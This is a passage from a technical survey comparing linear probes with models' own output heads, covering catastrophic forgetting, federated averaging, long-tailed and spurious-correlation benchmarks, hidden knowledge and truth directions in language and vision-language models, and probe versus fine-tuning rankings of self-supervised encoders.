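for two old classes, which is 1/(2V) in terms of the CDNV, V. In words, if the buffer contains any old data at all, this ratio never shrinks to zero, so the old classes keep some separation. The level it settles at is proportional to π²/(1 − π)², where π grows with the buffer and measures how far the old classes still behave like current training classes. Raising π from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies that level by about five. Without a buffer, weight decay can erase the separation between the means.

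The theorem promises less than it may seem to. A ratio above zero can still be too small for good accuracy, and the proof assumes that old features are a simple mixture of two extremes, fully replayed and fully forgotten. The features can also fare badly in practice. When Lanzillotta and colleagues squeezed a ResNet's last layer to ten features and replayed 5% of the old CIFAR-100 images, deep forgetting was substantial too:

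| What changes between tasks | Shallow forgetting (points) | Deep forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| New classes, one shared head | 52.27 | 26.15 |
| New kinds of image, same labels and head | 46.38 | 35.07 |
| New classes, a separate head for each task | 18.45 | 14.89 |

The output layer's part of the problem comes from neural collapse. The network trains repeatedly on the few stored images, so their features shrink onto their class means, while the features of old images that weren't stored stay spread out. Training then fits the output layer's boundary to stored features that don't reflect this spread.

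For example, let the old images of class A have features (1 + 2a, a) and those of class B (−1 + 2a, a), where a is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The stored images have all collapsed to a = 0, so the buffer contains only the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A head that assigns features (x, y) to class A when x + ty is positive gives these points the same scores, 1 and −1, for every value of t, so the loss on them does not constrain t.

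| Head | Errors on stored images | Errors on all old images |
|---|---|---|
| t = −2 | 0% | 0% |
| t = 0 | 0% | 25% |
| t = 2 | 0% | 37.5% |

Weight decay would favour t = 0, which gives the shortest weight vector but is wrong a quarter of the time. A linear probe trained on all the old images would find t = −2.

Lanzillotta and colleagues tested the explanation by building LDA classifiers for Tiny-ImageNet from different statistics. LDA did well with the true class means and the true covariance. Ignoring the covariance, which turns LDA into the nearest-mean rule, cut accuracy sharply, and estimating the means from the buffer cut it further. With both the means and the covariance estimated from the buffer, LDA did worse than the network's own head. The probes that reveal the gap use the full old training sets, which a continual learner usually no longer has, so their accuracy doesn't show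 how much of the gap could be recovered using the buffer.

### Class means that follow the features

A prototype probe can partly correct for problems in the head, and it takes little computation. iCaRL, a continual-learning method that Rebuffi, Kolesnikov, Sperl and Lampert introduced in 2017, was among the first to treat the head and the features separately. It keeps a small set of images per class, chosen so that their mean feature vector is close to the mean of the whole class, and replays them during training. At test time it ignores the head, recomputes the class means from the stored images with the current encoder and applies the nearest-mean rule. If training reorders the features, it reorders the class means in the same way, so the predictions stay the same. A class also can't lose out because training has lowered its scores in the head, since the nearest-mean rule doesn't use those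 scores.

Davari and colleagues tried a simpler version that stores nothing during training. After the tenth CIFAR-100 task, they drew five random images per class and computed the class means from them.

| Method | First task | Average over ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, own heads | 20.8 | 35.5 |
| Nearest mean of five images | 48.0 | 53.9 |
| Replay of five images per class, own heads | 52.1 | 54.8 |

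Five images per class are enough to recover much of the accuracy the output heads had lost, with about half the computation of replay. But some of the gain must come from the encoder, because the nearest-mean network was trained with the supervised contrastive loss and the other two networks with cross-entropy.

In later work, Davari and colleagues note that plain replay with a large enough buffer matches or beats iCaRL in several studies, and Lanzillotta and colleagues found a gap between deep and shallow forgetting under iCaRL too. Their LDA experiment suggests one reason why nearest-mean classification falls short of a full linear probe. The class means are updated as the features change, but they leave out the features' covariance, and estimates of the means from a small buffer are poor.

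### Federated learning and the number of labels

Federated learning trains one network on data that stay with many owners, called clients. In federated averaging (FedAvg), a server sends the current network to every client, each client trains it on its own data, and the server averages the returned weights. Accuracy drops when the clients hold different classes. Training on a client without cat photos keeps lowering the network's cat scores, and averaging carries some of that drop from every such client into the shared output layer.

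*Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2026) measures how much of the damage is in the head. Ten clients trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds, with labels divided less evenly among them at smaller values of a parameter α. The researchers then froze the encoder and either trained a linear probe on the full training set or refitted the head on 200 images, 20 per class.

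| Client data | Head | Head refitted on 200 images | Linear probe | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 68.3 | 65.9 | 68.5 | 0.2 |
| α = 0.5 | 63.8 | 64.0 | 67.5 | 3.7 |
| α = 0.2 | 55.5 | 60.9 | 66.9 | 11.4 |
| α = 0.05 | 43.1 | 53.3 | 64.7 | 21.7 |

(The last gap uses the unrounded head accuracy, 43.05%.)

The head loses 25 points from the top row to the bottom, while the probe loses fewer than 4. In the bottom row, the head classifies no cats or deer correctly, though a linear classifier can still recover most of the class information.

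The size of the gap depends on how much labelled data the new readout receives. At α = 0.05, a new readout gains 21.7 points with 50,000 labelled images and 10.2 with 200. With evenly spread data, the 200-image refit makes a good head 2.4 points worse. The head has 4,096 input features, and by Cover's count a hyperplane can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 points in general position. Two hundred images are therefore too few to determine the boundary, as is a small replay buffer. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labelled data, because the refit also made only about 65 small updates to the old head, while the probe trained for 50 passes over the full set.

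At α = 0.05, the refit ends 15 points below the head trained on evenly spread data. Most of that gap probably comes from the limited refit, because the encoder's loss is only 3.8 points when measured with the full-data probe. The study, however, takes the gap as a sign that the encoder has deteriorated.

Most of the networks in the study were trained so that 99.9% of their weights are zero, which makes their inner workings easier to trace. In ordinary dense networks, the gap between the head and the probe at α = 0.05 was smaller but still large (49.9% against 65.8%). Refitting that head on 200 images raised it to 60.7%. The same refit lowered the head trained on evenly spread data from 74.2% to 62.7%, so the two encoders look almost equally good with 200 labels but are 8.4 points apart with all the labels.

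With evenly spread data, the probe on a sparse ResNet scored 54.0%, below the head's 59.7%. A linear probe can copy the head, so a shortfall this large on the same training data suggests that the probe's fixed learning rate and training length didn't suit these features. At α = 0.05, the probe trained with the same procedure scored 15.2 points above the head, and a well-fitted probe would probably show a larger gap.

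The last test resembles the shuffling example. The researchers passed features from the α = 0.05 network to the evenly trained network's head. The head classified 12.7% of the images correctly, barely above chance. After a linear map aligned the two networks' features, the same head scored 66.3%, higher than the linear probe's 64.7%. But fitting the map requires both networks' features for the same images, so it may have transferred some information from the better network. I would therefore put more weight on the probe's score.

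### Rare classes

The output layer can also be poorly matched to the test set when one network trains on one fixed dataset. Large photo collections usually have a long tail, with a few common classes and many rare ones, while benchmarks often test all classes equally.

Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, trained networks on long-tailed data in the ordinary way, froze the encoders and compared several new readouts. One was a linear head retrained with every class equally likely to be drawn, and another was the nearest-mean rule. A third kept the old head but divided each class's weight vector by a power of its length, because common classes had longer weight vectors.

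| Dataset and network | Original head | Nearest mean | Retrained head | Rescaled head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT, ResNeXt-50 | 44.4 | 47.3 | 49.5 | 49.4 |
| Places-LT, ResNet-152 | 30.2 | 36.4 | 36.7 | 37.9 |
| iNaturalist 2018, ResNet-50 | 65.8 | 63.1 | 67.6 | 69.3 |

On ImageNet-LT, whose classes have between 5 and 1,280 training images, retraining the head raised accuracy from 7.7% to 27.0% on classes with fewer than 20 images but lowered it from 65.9% to 61.5% on classes with more than 100. Rescaling the original head's weight vectors without changing their directions did about as well as retraining, so the head's main problem was the length of those vectors. The nearest-mean rule was less reliable. It lost the most accuracy on the common classes, and on iNaturalist it scored below the original head.

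Retraining both the encoder and the head on balanced data gave 46.3% accuracy, or 48.8% with a smaller learning rate, while retraining only the head gave 49.5%. Ordinary training had apparently produced good features for rare classes but a head that rarely predicted those classes.

Cross-entropy trains the original head to predict class probabilities for the training data, where some classes are far more common than others. If class c makes up a share π_c of the training set, subtracting log π_c from its score gives the best scores for a balanced test set. This correction differs by log(1280/5), or about 5.5, between the most and least common ImageNet-LT classes, so without it, an image that fits both equally well scores about 5.5 higher for the common class. The original head might well beat its replacements on test data with the same class frequencies as the training set.

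Balanced Softmax corrects for class frequency during training by adding the log of each class's frequency to its score in the loss, and omits this term at test time. In *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested whether the head of a network trained this way could still improve. They froze the encoder and retrained only the head on class-balanced batches. Accuracy on the rarest classes rose by a further 6.9 points on ImageNet-LT, though overall accuracy fell, and by 9.8 points on Places-LT. The encoder was unchanged, so the gain came from retraining the head. This confirms Kang and colleagues' main finding, and suggests that correcting the loss doesn't make up for how seldom the head is trained on examples of rare classes.

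### Shortcuts in the training data

Other patterns in the training data can bias the head even when class frequencies do not. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, 95% of the training images show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. A network trained on them classifies most images correctly but often fails when the background doesn't match the bird.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether such networks learn anything about the bird. They froze the encoder and fitted a new logistic regression to held-out images, with equal numbers from each combination of class and background. They did the same for hair colour in celebrity photos, where only 1% of the images show blond men, and for two text datasets. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination where the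 classifier is least accurate. Average accuracy weights each combination by its share of the training data.

| Dataset | Worst group, original head | Worst group, new head | Average, original head | Average, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

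On Waterbirds, the probe scores 18 points higher than the network's own output layer on the worst group but 4 points lower on average, with the same encoder and the same two readouts. The background is a useful clue when the test images resemble the training images, and the probe loses some of that benefit. A higher probe score can therefore come from the choice of test set as much as from a fault in the output layer.

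Most of the weakness was in the head, however. Group DRO, an established method that trains the whole network to do well on its worst group, reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, about the same as a new head on an ordinary encoder. It was 3 points better on MultiNLI. The new head also needs fresh data. Kirichenko and colleagues got clearly worse results when they refitted it on the original training images, probably because the network already classified nearly all of those correctly, so they provided little signal for changing the head.

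They tested when a probe fails, using images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed something harder to recognise. The bottom half always determined the label, and the digit matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. At 100%, the network relied entirely on the digit, and its worst-group accuracy was 0%. A probe could still classify the bottom half well when it showed another handwritten digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a photograph of a car or truck. At 95% and 99%, the probe came close to the best possible accuracy on all three kinds of image. A few training images where the digit didn't match the label were enough for the encoder to learn to recognise the bottom half, even if the output layer made little use of it.

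Follow-up work has mostly supported the method. Kirichenko and colleagues report that Izmailov and colleagues later found features from ordinary training highly competitive with those from specialised methods such as group DRO. Qiu and colleagues removed the need for balanced data by giving more weight to held-out examples that the network predicts poorly. However, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) report in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer, so a new head there cannot recover them. Fitting the new classifier to selected features from all layers gave significantly better worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

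## Do language models hold answers that their outputs do not give?

A language model's head scores every possible next token, and the model writes its answer by picking tokens using those scores. Its accuracy therefore also depends on the wording of the prompt and on how it picks each token. A probe instead reads a hidden state (the vector that the model computes at one token in one layer) and is trained on labelled examples. A correct probe prediction alongside a wrong written answer does not by itself show that the model held the answer, because the probe may have learned it from the labelled examples.

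### What survives into the output scores

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much information disappears between a model's hidden states and its answer. They tested three vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and write text. They used two sets of images: CLEVR, which has computer-drawn scenes with three to ten simple objects, and MSCOCO, which has natural photographs. The procedure for CLEVR was as follows:

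1. Show the model a scene and ask for a one-word reply to a question such as whether there is a blue cylinder in it.
2. At the first token of the reply, save the hidden state from every layer and the highest output scores.
3. Label each saved vector with a property of the scene, such as the colour of the object in the question.
4. Train a linear probe for each property on 80% of the images and test it on images that it has not seen.

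These are the CLEVR results for Qwen3-VL-8B, as accuracy averaged equally over classes. L is the number of layers, which is between 33 and 41 in these models.

| What the probe reads | Colour | Shape | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (chance) | 12 | 33 | 50 |
| Scores of "Yes" and "No" | 14 | 37 | 56 |
| Scores of all variants of yes and no | 36 | 54 | 65 |
| Top L scores | 84 | 87 | 73 |
| Top 5L scores | 85 | 100 | 84 |
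| Best hidden layer | 85 | 100 | 89 |

The questions often named the colour, so a probe could sometimes have got it from the text. But the probes also recovered properties that the questions did not mention, though less accurately.

Linear algebra explains why the scores hold so much. They are z = Wh, where h is the final hidden state after normalisation. W has far more rows than columns, and if its columns are linearly independent, then

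h = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀz

so the full list of scores determines h exactly. The large loss comes afterwards, when the model turns the scores into a single word. Whether a model's output "contains" something therefore depends on whether the output is the scores or the text.

Evidence of a hidden answer has to come from questions that the model gets wrong. None of this qualifies, because nobody asked the model for the colour.

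A hidden state can also contain less of the answer than the model goes on to write. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small models to add three-digit numbers and write the result one digit at a time, units first. The best models got every test sum right, but at the equals sign a linear probe could read only the units digit. Its accuracy on the tens and hundreds digits stayed near chance in every layer. In models that had to write the whole result as one token, the probe could read all three digits by the last layer. The digit-by-digit models apparently compute each digit only when they are about to write it, so a probe at the equals sign would badly underestimate how well they add.

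### Probes that judge an answer

Many studies of hidden knowledge train the probe to judge answers rather than produce them. The model reads a question and a candidate answer, and the experimenter saves a hidden state and labels it according to whether the answer was correct.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained such truthfulness probes on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, a probe on the last token of the reply had an AUC of 0.71. Moving the probe to the last token of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about Connecticut, raised the AUC to 0.85. The best method that used only output probabilities reached 0.75.

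They then drew 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. The table compares that choice with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token, and with the most frequent of the 30 answers.

| Model and task | Greedy | Most frequent | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, trivia | 63 | 67 | 71 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, arithmetic | 55 | 57 | 70 |
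| Mistral-7B, trivia | 63 | 65 | 62 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trivia | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, arithmetic | 89 | 91 | 91 |

The gains are larger on some kinds of question. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the right answer, once, but the probe chose Blaenavon. The probe chose the right answer on 53% of trivia questions like this, where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but gave the right one at least once.

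The most frequent answer scores zero on those questions by definition, so a random draw, which scored 15%, is the better comparison. Where the model usually answered correctly, the probe's choice was right only 89% of the time, compared with 99% for the most frequent answer. The table's figures include both the probe's gains and its losses, which cancel out for the plain Mistral-7B.

### Knowledge as ranking

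Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave hidden knowledge a formal definition. For one question, take every pair of a correct and an incorrect candidate answer. A scoring method's knowledge of the fact is

K = share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score

Knowledge counts as hidden if some score computed from the hidden states has a higher average K than every score computed from the output probabilities. The test covered three models and about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. The candidates for each question were up to 1,000 answers sampled from the model, plus the true answer if it was not among them.

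One output score was the probability of writing the answer. Another was P(True), the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The comparison with P(True) is important because a probe reading a finished answer has an advantage over the output head, which produces the first token before the rest exists. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) finds that part of the truth signal comes from the generated answer itself. P(True) is also computed from the finished answer, so it has the same advantage, and it beat the other output scores in every setting.

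The probe still beat P(True) for all three models and all four kinds of fact. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best output score, with the difference ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible output score, but only three were tested, so a better prompt could shrink the gap.

One of their examples asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. These are Gemma's scores:

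| Candidate | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe scores both correct answers above the four incorrect ones, but all six scores are below 0.5, so a 0.5 threshold for accepting answers would reject them all. K measures only how well a method ranks answers to the same question, and most people mean more than that by "knowing a fact".

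For 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the candidate answers perfectly even though the model never wrote a correct answer in 1,000 samples. Letting the probe choose among the samples raised accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% under greedy decoding to 23.7%. Accuracy rose to 32.0% if the true answer was always among the candidates.

### Vision-language models and their encoders

Most vision-language models (VLMs) join a vision encoder to a language model through a small projection layer. Researchers can therefore compare a VLM's written answers with a simple readout of its encoder alone.

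*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared VLMs with their own vision encoders on six visual tasks, including judging depth and finding matching points in two images. The VLMs did far worse, often scoring close to chance. For matching points, the encoder's answer can be read out by choosing the candidate whose features are most similar to the reference point's, a nearest-neighbour rule that needs no training labels. The visual features remained about as useful in every layer of the VLM as in the encoder, so the language model was receiving them.

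*Sophon* (2026) finds a similar gap on spatial questions. Probes on five frozen encoders scored 83–85%, while open VLMs built on those encoders scored 35–55%. When a VLM was wrong, the correct answer was typically its second choice. This does not always indicate a near miss, because some questions had only two possible answers, so the correct one would almost always come second when the VLM was wrong.

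Probing at several points shows where the information gets lost. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) includes these results for recognising objects in PASCAL VOC photographs:

| Readout | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the vision encoder | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Probe after the projection layer | 99.0 | 98.6 |
| Probe on the language model's response | 57.6 | 95.0 |
| Written answer | 38.0 | 70.0 |

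In BLIP-2, most of the loss in accuracy occurs inside the language model. In InstructBLIP, the class is still easy to read from the response features, but accuracy drops by 25 points between those features and the generated text.

The same study found that vision encoders capture the arrangement of objects poorly, which seems to contradict *Sophon*. However, the tasks differ, and the choice of readout may also matter. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a readout that first selected the relevant image patches could match colours to shapes, while averaging all the patches from the same encoder worked poorly in cluttered scenes.

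### What could the labels have taught the probe?

A model answering a prompt turns its features into words in one fixed way, whereas training a probe means searching a set of linear rules for the one that best fits the labels. The probe might therefore succeed at a task the model never learned.

In Gekhman and colleagues' study, the linear probe can't have learned the test facts from its training labels, because those facts were kept out of the training data and examples about some authors don't reveal who wrote a different book. The probe can, however, learn a correlate of correctness. The correct training examples were mostly greedy answers and the wrong ones came from random sampling, so it might have learned to favour probable answers. But that would have put the correct answers the model never sampled at the bottom of the ranking, and in many cases the probe put them at the top. It might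 still have learned to favour well-formed names, since the never-sampled answers were added from a database while the other candidates came from the model. In that case, its results would somewhat overstate the model's knowledge.

Orgad and colleagues' probes seem to depend more on the tasks they were trained on. The researchers trained each probe on one of ten datasets and tested it on the others. Most scored above chance, but they rarely beat a method that used only output probabilities, except between tasks that need similar skills, such as different kinds of factual recall. The researchers conclude that models encode truth in several separate ways, but the results fit equally well with each probe having learned what correct answers look like in its own dataset. Control tasks, which train a probe on random labels, can show how much the probe learns by itself.

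In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested one correlate of truth, the likelihood of the text. They trained probes on text with no factual content whose last token was either very likely or unlikely, then applied them to true and false statements. These probes worked on some datasets but did worse than chance on others, including negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in France", where the likely ending is often the false one. Probes trained on true and false statements did better, so they detected something beyond likelihood. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that these probes could still be detecting whether a statement is commonly believed rather than whether it is true.

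Another limitation is that a probe with two classes has to label every statement true or false, even if the model has no information about it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues for a third class for such statements.

### Asking again, with examples or training

A bad prompt can make a model's accuracy understate what it can do. Frontera Del Valle (2026), in *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models*, asked Qwen3-VL-4B which of nine places in a photograph held a named object. The model was right 68.5% of the time when the options were in English and 20.0% when the same places were given as pixel coordinates, with chance at 11.1%. Someone who had tried only coordinates and then trained a probe would have found a large gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's, and might have called it hidden knowledge. Output biases, such as a tendency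 to choose option A regardless of the question, can have the same effect. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) points out that a gap which disappears after correcting for such biases is not evidence of a deeper failure.

Few-shot prompting makes the comparison fairer by putting some labelled examples in the prompt. Marks and Tegmark tried it on their statements, varying the number of examples and setting the threshold so that the model classified half of the statements as true, but it remained a surprisingly weak baseline. They tested only LLaMA-2 models, and the examples may help newer models more. Fu and colleagues trained up to ten extra vectors at the start of the prompt, with only small gains.

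Fine-tuning often closes more of the gap. *Hidden in plain sight* compares fine-tuning the vision encoder, the projection layer and the language model separately, and reports the largest improvement from fine-tuning the language model. This suggests that the language model was failing to use the features. But the language model is usually the largest component, so it also has the most capacity to learn the task from the new labels. *DepthLM* reports that fine-tuning on text with sparse labels can bring VLMs to expert-level depth estimates. Like the accuracy of a trained probe, this result shows what can be learned with training, but not how much of the skill was already there.

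### Difference of means or logistic regression?

Marks and Tegmark also compared two ways of finding a truth direction in the hidden states. One is logistic regression. The other takes the mean hidden state of the true statements, μ⁺, and subtracts the mean of the false ones, μ⁻:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

With two classes, this is a prototype probe. The version for test data resembling the training data replaces θ with Σ⁻¹θ, which makes it linear discriminant analysis (LDA).

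The probes read the hidden state at the full stop after statements about cities, numbers or Spanish words. Both methods classified new kinds of statement about equally well in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, but the difference of means did worse in the 7-billion-parameter model.

The two directions can be far apart, because the best boundary tilts to avoid other features. Suppose the true and false means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and some other feature moves both coordinates up and down together, so that

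Σ = [1.1, 1; 1, 1.1]

For Gaussian clouds, logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹θ, which here is proportional to (1.1, −1) and lies 42° from θ. It misclassifies about 1% of statements, compared with 17% for the nearest-mean rule. But if later layers read truth from the first coordinate, this direction is a poor one to push along. Moving the average false statement along it until its probe score matches that of the average true statement covers only 55% of the distance between the means in the first coordinate.

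Marks and Tegmark tried such pushes on real models. They gave the model labelled examples followed by a new statement about a Spanish word, then added the direction to the hidden states at the end of the statement if it was false, or subtracted it if it was true. They measured the change in P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), scaled so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels a false statement TRUE as confidently as it labels a true one, or the reverse for a true statement.

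| Training text | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

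With truth-labelled training text, the difference of means had a larger effect than logistic regression in all eight comparisons on the 13B model and in six of eight on the 70B model. *MURANO* (2026) repeated the 13B test on cities with negations and got 0.88 and 0.98, close to the original 0.85 and 0.97. Classification accuracy was harder to reproduce, differing by up to 10.5 points.

So two probes can classify equally well and have very different effects on the output. Another drawback of logistic regression is that its direction depends on how the experimenter fits the probe, so *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) leaves this method out of its main evaluation.

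In the bottom two rows, adding the likely-text direction often changes the model's answer, even though the direction classifies truth poorly. This may be because likelihood and truth are strongly correlated on these statements (r = 0.95). A large intervention effect therefore shows that a direction influences the answer, but not that it represents truth.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

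Interventions still help show whether the model's later computation uses the information, which probe accuracy can't show. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) examines vision-language models that miscount objects and finds that the directions encoding the true count differ substantially from those encoding the model's answer. Strengthening the true-count direction improved accuracy, while random directions lowered it. This is better evidence of use than a probe score, because the model itself produced the better answers.

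*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines how a correct count gets lost, using altered images in which the true count differs from the familiar one, such as an animal with an extra leg. When a Qwen model gave the familiar count, a probe in some middle layer assigned the true count over 50% probability in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter version and 62.5% for the 7-billion one. Later layers increasingly favoured the familiar count. The probes were small neural networks, which are more flexible than linear probes, but in the remaining cases even they did not assign the true count over 50% probability.

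Some interventions need no labels, so a probe's labels can't explain any gain in accuracy they produce. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, masked the input to emphasise the image regions that a VLM's deep layers attended to, and accuracy rose in four model families without any training.

Results for text are more mixed. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds some truth directions that are specific to one domain and others that work across domains. The general directions may be good enough for detecting falsehoods, but the domain-specific ones were better at changing the model's behaviour. Even their average effect was small.

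### Hidden knowledge or a trained reader?

These gaps may arise because the model computes the answer but does not output it, or because its hidden states contain the information needed for an answer and the probe learned from its labels how to combine that information.

The first reading has good support for facts, but only as a claim about ranking answers. Gekhman and colleagues' probe was not trained on the test facts, so the information that separated right answers from wrong ones had to come from the model. The support is weaker for Orgad and colleagues' probes, whose success was mostly limited to the kind of task they were trained on.

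For vision encoders, the second reading is often closer to the truth. Many encoders learned their features before anyone connected them to a language model, so a good readout of the encoder is evidence about the encoder. The VLM as a whole may never have learned to put those features into words. To show that the VLM holds the answer, an experimenter has to get it from the VLM itself without teaching it the task. A clearer prompt or Liu et al.'s masking can do that. Steering along the count direction nearly meets this standard, but finding the direction required labels.

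## Do probe scores predict accuracy after fine-tuning?

A masked autoencoder learns from unlabelled images by filling in missing parts. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) cut each image into patches, hid a random 75% of them, and trained a vision transformer encoder and a small decoder to reconstruct the hidden pixels. They then discarded the decoder. With ViT-L, an encoder with about 300 million weights, a linear probe on the frozen features scored 75.8% on ImageNet. MoCo v3, a contrastive method, scored 77.6% with the same architecture. Contrastive methods train an encoder to give similar features to two crops of one image and different features to crops of other images.

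MoCo v3 had the higher linear-probe score, but the masked autoencoder (MAE) was more accurate after fine-tuning. With all the weights trained further on ImageNet's labels, MAE reached 85.9% and MoCo v3 84.1%. The same architecture reached 82.6% when trained from random weights, so masked pretraining added 3.3 points and contrastive pretraining added 1.5.

The gaps are wider in the smaller ViT-B. *Context Autoencoder for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) compares several ways of pretraining it, including its own masked method, CAE:

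| Method | Pretraining task | Linear probe | Fine-tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iBOT | Matching crops and filling in patches | 79.5 | 83.8 | 4.3 |
| DINO | Matching crops | 77.3 | 83.3 | 6.0 |
| MoCo v3 | Matching crops | 76.2 | 83.0 | 6.8 |
| CAE | Filling in patches | 71.4 | 83.9 | 12.5 |
| MAE | Filling in patches | 67.8 | 83.6 | 15.8 |
| BEiT | Filling in patches | 37.6 | 83.0 | 45.4 |

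The linear scores span 42 points and the fine-tuned scores less than one. CAE comes fourth by linear probe and first after fine-tuning. A common way to measure how well two such orderings agree is the Spearman rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of encoders and d is the difference between an encoder's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For these six encoders it is about 0.3.

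Some of that disagreement is noise. ImageNet has so many labelled images that ViT-B reaches 82.3% when trained from random weights, so pretraining can add little. Each score also varies by about 0.2 points by chance, so several models could easily swap places in the fine-tuned ranking.

Noise doesn't explain everything, though. MoCo v3 had a higher linear-probe score on ImageNet than the masked autoencoder, but it did worse when He and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-L to detect objects in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The masked autoencoder reached an average precision of 53.3 out of 100, while MoCo v3 reached 49.3, no better than pretraining on labels.

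### What fine-tuning can change

A probe takes the features as they are, while fine-tuning treats the weights as a starting point. Write the score of one class as f(x) = w·h(x; θ), where θ stands for all the encoder's weights. A small change to the weights changes the score by approximately

Δf ≈ h(x)·Δw + w·(∂h/∂θ)Δθ

A linear probe trains only a classifier on top of fixed features. Fine-tuning also trains the encoder, which has about 86 million weights in ViT-B. If the features hold class information that a linear boundary cannot use, a modest change to the encoder may be enough to make the classes linearly separable. The probe score does not show how large that change would have to be.

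He and colleagues found that decoder depth affected linear accuracy much more than fine-tuned accuracy. With a decoder of one transformer block, linear accuracy was 65.5% and fine-tuned accuracy 84.8%. With eight blocks, the figures were 73.5% and 84.9%. Their explanation is that the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstructing pixels. A deep decoder can do this itself, but with a shallow one the encoder's last layers have to do it, which makes their output less suitable for recognising objects. Fine-tuning largely removes this disadvantage because, unlike a probe, it can retrain those layers.

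Training the network to predict codes from a separate image compressor, instead of raw pixels, raised fine-tuned accuracy from 84.9% to 85.3% but lowered linear-probe accuracy from 73.5% to 71.6%.

Across the 19 distinct settings in the experiments by He et al., the rank correlation between linear and fine-tuned accuracy works out at about 0.35, which is weak but positive. Their description of the two as "largely uncorrelated" is therefore slightly too strong. For example, one way of choosing which patches to hide gave the lowest fine-tuned score and the second-lowest linear score.

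### Twenty-six encoders and eleven datasets

Probes did better in the broadest test of this question. In *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024) evaluated 26 ResNet-50 and ViT-B encoders that other groups had pretrained on ImageNet without labels. They scored each encoder on ImageNet using k-NN, a linear probe, and fine-tuning on 100%, 10% and 1% of the labels. They also ran k-NN, a linear probe and full fine-tuning on eleven other datasets, fitting each to the new dataset's own labels. They used the same settings for every encoder in a given test, because published scores reflect different amounts of tuning. They then computed rank correlations between the ImageNet scores and the scores on the other datasets.

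k-NN and linear accuracy on ImageNet had a rank correlation of 0.99 once the features were normalised, so for ranking encoders it hardly mattered which probe they used. Averaged over all the transfer measures and datasets, the linear probe was the best predictor, at 0.85, and k-NN was close behind at 0.84.

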